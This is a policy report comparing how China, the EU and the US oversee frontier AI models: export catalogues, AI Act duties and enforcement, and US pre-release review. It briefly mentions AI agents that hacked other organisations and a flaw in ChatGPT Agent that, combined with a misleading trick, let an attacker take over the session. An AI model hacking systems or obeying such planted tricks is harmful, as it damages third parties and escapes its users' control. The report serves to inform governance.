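On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The catalogue dates from 2001, and its previous revision (CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025)) added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. It covers civilian know-how, and Trivium China (2026), a research firm, distinguishes it from the better-known controls on "dual-use" goods, which Beijing has used to restrict critical minerals in trade disputes.

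A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV explained how the AI rules would work, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). "Important data" and the more sensitive "core data" are legal categories in China.

| Technology | Export banned | Export restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on core data | Trained on important data, whatever the model's size |
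| Large models, by scale or ability | | Over 10^26 operations of training compute, over 2 trillion parameters, or among the world's ten most capable |
| AI agents | Built mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government affairs | Above a set level of performance |

The list also includes high-speed links for large computing clusters. It covers design techniques for some AI and memory chips too, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

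China, whose filing rules have no compute threshold, has proposed one for exports. The proposed threshold equals the one in the revoked American executive order and is ten times the EU's. Some current models would qualify on size alone. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test would keep up with the technology without amendment, but a developer cannot know before training where its model will rank, and the ministries would have to decide which ranking to use.

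The proposal distinguishes between transferring a model and serving it online. The controls would not apply if a Brazilian bank used a restricted Chinese model through the developer's app, website or programming interface, but installing the model on the bank's own computers would count as an export. Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

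Drawing the line there is sensible because the Chinese authorities can tell a developer to switch off a model it serves online, but the developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computers. The commerce ministry says the controls are meant partly to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own, and to keep AI under human control. But foreigners could misuse an online model too, so the line is better suited to retaining the technology than to preventing harm.

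Open-weight releases face lighter controls. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) says the draft provides automatic licensing for them, under which an authority would normally approve any application that is in order. Technology already in the public domain is exempt. Officials would therefore have one chance to object to an open release, just before it happened, and under automatic licensing they would seldom object. They would mainly gain advance notice of what each company was about to release.

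The ministries took comments until 15 November, but a temporary duty to register certain exports in advance applied at once and lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. On 22 October, six days after the duty began, the CCTV-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. As ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) observes, people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration gave the companies permission to continue under the new rules.

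Officials talked to the industry before the October draft. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a July report that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies. Reuters reported the same month that the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The draft does not restrict online access, perhaps partly because of what the companies said.

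### Does direction need a statute?

The argument for considering direction China's strongest lever is that it needs no new law, which would take years and whose wording a company could dispute. An official can telephone a founder at any stage, including during training or internal deployment. The founder may have the legal right to refuse, but officials control the filings, chips, investment and permission for staff to travel that the company needs.

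The campaign against internet platforms from 2020 to 2022 is the best historical support for this view. In November 2020 the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised financial regulators in public. In April 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan. Later that year Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes that the party favoured, though no law required them to.

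However, the authorities fined Alibaba under the competition law, and in the Manus case they tried several legal regimes before finding one that fitted. Officials seem to want a statutory basis for acting when a case involves a lot of money or a foreign company. The measures that needed no statute, such as the advice on chips and the early travel limits, are also the least publicly documented, and much of the information about them comes from anonymous sources. Officials did not stop a model because of a dangerous ability in any of the cases here. They probably could, but any account of how quickly they would act, and on what information, is a guess.

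Officials also differ in what they want. The CAC alone issued the draft of the generative AI rules in April 2023, which MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* connects with its focus on online content. Six other bodies, including the NDRC and the science and industry ministries, joined it in issuing the final version, which was milder. More recently, the commerce ministry, or MOFCOM, publicly defended Chinese AI companies against American threats of sanctions. But in September 2026, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the CAC was examining two of those companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, on suspicion of passing users' queries to the American model Claude.

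Private instructions are also easy to misread. A company may do less than officials want, or more. The security standard limits how often a chatbot may refuse harmless questions, which suggests that officials have seen companies do too much. In 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal, the CAC suggested that the ride-hailing company Didi delay its New York listing but did not order it to. Didi listed on 30 June. Within days the CAC opened a security review and told app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company 8 billion yuan. The CAC eventually put the requirement in writing, and since February 2022 platforms holding personal data on more than a million users have had to apply for a security review before listing abroad.

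## Legal duties backed by fines: the EU AI Act

A company can release a new AI model in the European Union without asking a regulator's permission. The EU's AI Act instead imposes *standing duties*, which apply automatically to every company for as long as the law covers it. Employers have a similar duty to keep their workplaces safe. They don't need official approval for each machine, but an inspector may later fine them if a safety guard is missing.

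Under a licence or China's filing procedure, the regulator decides before the launch. A standing duty instead leaves the company to judge whether it has done enough, and the regulator has to discover and prove that it hasn't. A standing duty is also binding, whereas a company can abandon a voluntary commitment, such as a promise to let a government institute test a model, without breaching any duty to test.

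The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

### Which models and companies the rules cover

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of computation is typical of a model with about a billion parameters and is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. However, a large model that only transcribes speech may be too narrow to count, and a smaller model may count if it is versatile enough.

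The duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company can place a model on the market through an app, a programming interface, a cloud service or a download. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and even then it has to document only its own changes. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model by fine-tuning it will almost never become a provider, because fine-tuning needs so little compute.

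The Act partly covers internal deployment. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses that affect neither customers nor people's rights are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. A frontier developer's internal use may therefore fall under the Act, whereas China's filing rules exclude it. But this reading relies on a recital, an explanatory passage that courts use to interpret a law but that creates no duties. The Act also exempts research, and lawyers disagree about how much of a developer's testing this exemption covers.

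### The 10^25 presumption

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model above the 10^25 threshold has them. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps that threshold.

Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER V*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the deadline can fall before training ends. The Commission may then know about a model months before its release, whereas China's filing system would give the CAC no such notice.

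The developer can use the notification to argue that the presumption is wrong in its case. For example, a company that uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that performs poorly could submit test results showing that the model is well behind the leading ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the company. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer can't delay them by making a weak argument.

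The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria include how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can use, according to the Commission's answers to questions from businesses. The Commission can act on its own initiative only if it already knows about the model.

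### What providers have to do

Most of the duties that apply to every provider concern documents.

| Duty | Article | Free and open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, and give it to the AI Office on request | 53 | Exempt |
| Inform companies that build products on the model | 53 | Exempt |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | Applies |
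| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | 54 | Exempt |

The technical documentation describes the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the model's parameters and let people use, change and share it for free. A model with systemic risk loses the exemptions even if it is open.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack. The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or what level of risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice gives more detail.

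### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. It asks them to work through roughly these steps:

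1. Write a framework that describes how the company will assess and limit severe risks, who is responsible, and what level of risk it will accept. Give the AI Office a copy.
2. Identify the risks. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and look for others specific to the model.
3. Test the model, trying hard to draw out dangerous abilities, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Outside evaluators should normally take part, although there are exceptions, for example if the company can't find qualified ones.
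4. Compare the results with the limits in the framework, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, then assess it again.
5. Protect the model's parameters against theft, including by the company's own staff.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. A company acting in good faith may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late.
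7. Keep monitoring the model after release, report serious incidents and update the assessment.

Steps 3 and 4 have to take account of agents. The European Commission points to several passages in the chapter that cover a model's autonomous abilities and its use as an agent.

Under step 6, the AI Office may receive the full report on the day of release or up to three weeks later, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply. This makes the arrangement very different from a licence. If officials disagree with the developer's conclusions, people will probably already be using the model.

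### Who signed, and what signing changes

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

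Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The code's wording contradicts his second claim. The law firm Paul Weiss notes in *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI* that the code is meant to help companies meet existing obligations without adding new ones. Detailed guidance can still be a burden, since a company that does less has to explain why. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories either, so DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the same position as Meta for any model they place on the EU market.

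A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Articles 53 to 55, but it has to prove its compliance differently. A signatory can point to the code, while a company that has not signed must describe its own methods and persuade the Commission that they are adequate. The Commission warned in its July 2025 guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information. During the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission must still take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

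### The AI Office's powers, from a letter to a recall

The Commission's mildest power, under Article 91, is to demand a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the Commission sends a formal request. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

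The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler thinks their title, "Simple request for information", understated their importance. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

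If documents do not settle the question, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that host it, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logging so the company can't see which tests officials are running.

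The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible safeguard, but it could considerably shrink the pool of eligible experts, because many people with experience testing frontier models gained it by working with the developers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, or that it restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can also request measures to reduce the risk. These are called requests, but a company that fails to comply risks a fine. During a structured dialogue, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, and the Commission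 may make them binding and close the matter. Withdrawing or recalling an open-weight model would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

The procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, which makes them the closest thing in the EU's rules to a veto over a release. The Commission must also make an initial finding that the developer has probably broken the Act. A developer could challenge the power in court because the Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures.

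Article 101 sets the heaviest financial penalty. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

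Fines are therefore likely to be slow. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Under the AI Act, the Commission has made inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked other organisations. By early December 2026, it had only requested information, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

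### How large a fine could be

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of a little over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, the maximum fine on Google in 2026 would be a little over $12 billion:

0.03 × $400 billion = $12 billion

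OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $390 million. The ceiling depends on the size of the business, not the danger of the model. Google could owe about thirty times as much as OpenAI for the same offence, largely because of its advertising income. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales could train a frontier model and face a maximum fine much smaller than its computing bill.

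Basing the fine on the previous year's turnover also helps companies that are growing quickly. If a developer's revenue triples in a year, the maximum fine is only 1% of its current revenue. The actual fine may be lower, because the Commission has to set a proportionate amount based on the nature, gravity and duration of the offence. An order to withdraw its main model could easily cost a fast-growing developer more than the largest possible fine.

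### Older models and the 2026 amendments

Article 111(3) gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that its developer trains further as the same model, so a company could keep improving an old model without losing the extra time. But frontier developers replace their models so often that few of the most capable models in 2027 are likely to date from before August 2025.

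The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for certain "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

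The amendments affect frontier developers mainly through their products. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI *system*, such as a chatbot. The AI Office was already solely responsible for systems made by the developer of the underlying model. With some exceptions, it is now also solely responsible for systems made by another company in the model developer's corporate group, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

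For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also inspect premises and impose periodic penalties, which mount up until a company complies. The Act's articles on models contain no power of inspection. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties when it explains how to calculate the amount of a penalty, but it does not expressly allow the Commission to impose them on a model's provider. The AI Office may therefore have stronger powers to inspect a company's premises when investigating a chatbot than when investigating the underlying model.

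### The scientific panel and national authorities

The scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a model by issuing a "qualified alert" under Article 90. An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and its members can carry out evaluations. The panel doesn't give orders itself, so its influence depends on whether the Commission is willing to act.

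National authorities have little direct power over frontier models, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for them. But national authorities supervise many of the systems that other companies build on those models. If a Spanish bank uses an American model to assess loan applications, for example, Spain's authorities would generally supervise the bank's system while the AI Office supervises the model. A national authority that needs the model's documentation can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

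Member states were supposed to name a single contact point by August 2025, but only eight had told the Commission of one by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai. The delay does little to weaken control over the models themselves, but it matters more for their uses, because a model that meets all the Act's requirements for models can still be part of a badly designed loan system.

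### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The code requires each developer to define its own limits in measurable terms, justify them and then respect them, but it does not prescribe a common level. One company might refuse to release a model that gives a trained biologist significant help with a known pathogen, while another might refuse only if the model lets a novice create a new pathogen. The second limit permits far more dangerous models, yet both companies could follow the code's steps conscientiously. A company under commercial pressure also has a reason to set its limit just above what its next model can do.

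China's security standard sets fixed pass marks, and companies mostly run the tests themselves. In the EU, companies choose the limits, but the AI Office can run its own tests with full access to the model. China's approach makes it harder for companies to loosen the limits, although its pass marks mainly cover political and social content. A single EU limit on how much a model can help someone build biological weapons would be harder to write, because researchers disagree about how to measure such help and the tests quickly become outdated.

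The European Commission and the AI Board have judged the code adequate, and the Commission describes the safety chapter as "concrete state-of-the-art practices". The Commission's enforcement powers also partly address the criticism. The duty to reduce systemic risk comes from Article 55, so a developer that has kept within its own limits may still have broken the law. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can request stronger safeguards regardless of what the company's framework allows.

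The Commission's power to overrule a developer's risk limit is so far weaker in practice than on paper. The Commission would have to show that the remaining risk was too high under a law that does not define "too high". It would probably face a company with more technical staff and good lawyers. Until it wins such a case, developers have considerable freedom to decide what Article 55 requires of them.

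## Voluntary review before release: the US federal government

Since June 2026, the US federal government has invited developers to submit their most capable models for review before release. The review is voluntary, meaning a developer can decline it without breaking any law. The EU can fine a developer that refuses to let officials test its model, but the US has no equivalent federal law for frontier AI.

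Declining may still hurt a developer, because the government is a large customer, controls exports, and can use powers unrelated to model safety against a company that displeases it. Participation could also become an industry norm, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In July, before officials had settled the details, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the review was really voluntary as an open question. By then the government had already intervened in the releases of two developers.

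### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The order applies to "covered frontier models", a category based on cyber capabilities such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides what result makes a model "covered".

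Unlike the EU's compute threshold, a test of ability can identify a small model that is very good at hacking, and it doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. But because the tests are classified, a developer can't work out for itself whether a model qualifies, and outsiders can't check the result. The threshold also covers only the danger of cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

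The order describes a process with three parts:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

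Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the government could have the model for more than 30 days before the public does. However, the developer may have been using the model in its own work for months by then, and the order doesn't address internal deployment.

Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They consult White House officials and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order does not mention CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests frontier models.

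The NSA's director therefore both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agencies is responsible for catching mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The order contains none, so a company that doesn't get early access cannot tell what it lacked.

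The order does not let officials approve or block a release. Section 3(c) expressly rules out using Section 3 to create a mandatory licence or permit. But Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so an agency that could already stop a model could still do so.

### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

By the middle of June, the Commerce Department had put export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw them entirely, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). An export rule can take a product away from Americans because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to shut everyone out.

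The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the models were unavailable for more than two weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) paraphrased Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as announcing that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. Giving approval is the role of a licensing authority, but four weeks earlier the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

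The Commerce Department had shown that it could get a frontier model off the market. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the department had not told even Anthropic why it acted. Other developers therefore could not tell which ability or safeguard would lead to the same treatment.

While Anthropic's models were still unavailable, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied. NBC Palm Springs reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. The company said publicly that this should not become the norm, arguing that it also kept the model from people defending computer systems.

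OpenAI could legally have refused. But officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as the Anthropic models, and OpenAI could see what had happened to those models. It is hard to know how much this influenced the company, which also had commercial and political reasons to stay on good terms with the White House.

In July the administration began to decide which companies could have early access to new frontier models, two people told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Developers had previously chosen their own early users. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Choosing early users is different from approving a public launch, but while a model is available only to early users,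 everyone else is unable to use it, much as if the government had refused to approve its release.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials had arranged to discuss it with industry on 4 August.

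CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret five weeks later. Large developers had seen a preview, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy helps established companies, since a start-up can't prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't read. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

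Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the documents (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government answered quickly with 132 pages that revealed very little (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

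There are good reasons to keep the tests secret: if the questions were published, developers would know what to train for and attackers might learn what the NSA considers possible. Those reasons don't apply to the review procedure, which includes how long a review takes, what officials do when they find something alarming and whether a developer can dispute the result. China publishes its pass marks and the EU publishes its procedure for testing models, so outsiders can at least criticise them.

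The NSA has an important role in the testing programme. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Access to a model before release may give officials better information than any company report, because they can try things that the developer didn't think of. But without a list of participants, Congress and the public can't tell which developers the government lacks this information about.

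### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on testing and reducing risks. They let CAISI test and advise, but not delay a launch.

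Advice can be enough when a developer agrees that there is a problem. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that misled the AI could take control of the computer session. OpenAI said that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The advice worked because the company had every reason to want the flaws fixed. A voluntary agreement is much weaker if the testers recommend postponing a profitable release and the developer disagrees.

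The centre's position within government has also become less certain. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. It gives the centre's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI. Closer ties with the White House could get worrying test results to people with power sooner, but could also make testers reluctant to report results the White House doesn't want.

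### Promises with dates

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the end of September 2026. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, accept independent audits and have a board-level committee review the results. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

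The companies added dates in December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
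| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is keeping to them |

The deadlines make it easier to notice when a company breaks a commitment, but most of them are for setup steps. For example, a company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The companies also write the standards their boards will use to judge them.

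Two weeks before the September agreement, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Among the signatories, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the agreement as "a start".

### Buying power and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

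The government can use its contracts to require a developer to submit to tests, keep logs or store a model securely before any agency buys access. Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" used this power to demand political neutrality in the language models that agencies buy. Companies can avoid such conditions by giving up federal business, though this is hard for those that depend on it.

In early 2026 the Pentagon went further and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. A company with this label can lose business from defence contractors as well as from the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

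In the dispute, the government used procurement to try to remove a limit that a developer had set on the use of its own model. The export controls on Fable and Mythos came later, as Zafar points out, but that doesn't establish that the dispute led to them.

### Export controls on chips

The best-known American export controls apply to chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls can make a Chinese developer train with fewer or worse chips and can stop an American developer from building a data centre in certain countries, but they don't let officials halt a training run in the United States.

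Enforcement depends on knowing where chips end up after the sale. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, and that Huang said he had been unaware of it.

The Biden administration tried to extend export licensing to models. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the parameters of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. A year later, the administration instead used export law against two named models, which was quicker than writing a general rule but gave other companies no threshold to plan around.

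### Emergency production powers

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's when necessary for national defence. For an AI developer, that might mean supplying computing capacity or a model to the military ahead of commercial customers. The Act also lets the government demand information about an industry.

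President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. In 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

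The 2023 duty did not allow officials to block anything either, but it was binding and began before a model existed, so officials could have learned of a dangerous project while it was under way. The 2026 order can give them the model itself, which is more useful than a report, but only near the end of development and only if the developer agrees.

The government can still use its powers under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to make the company remove its restrictions. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this. It was written for goods such as steel, and a court might not accept that it lets the government order a company to redesign a model. If it does, the government could in principle also use it to make a company add safeguards.

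### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. It can't require a safety test before release, but it can sue a developer that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have. It can then obtain an order to stop the false claims, followed by years of monitoring. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. The FTC could try the same remedy on a frontier developer, although forcing it to delete a model worth billions of dollars would mean a long court fight.

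This gives voluntary commitments some legal force. A developer doesn't have to promise an audit, but it may be breaking the law if it tells customers that an auditor has checked its model when none has. The FTC would have to find out and choose to act, and Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC off his September list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

### Three proposals in Congress

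Eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By early December there were three serious proposals for frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

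| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

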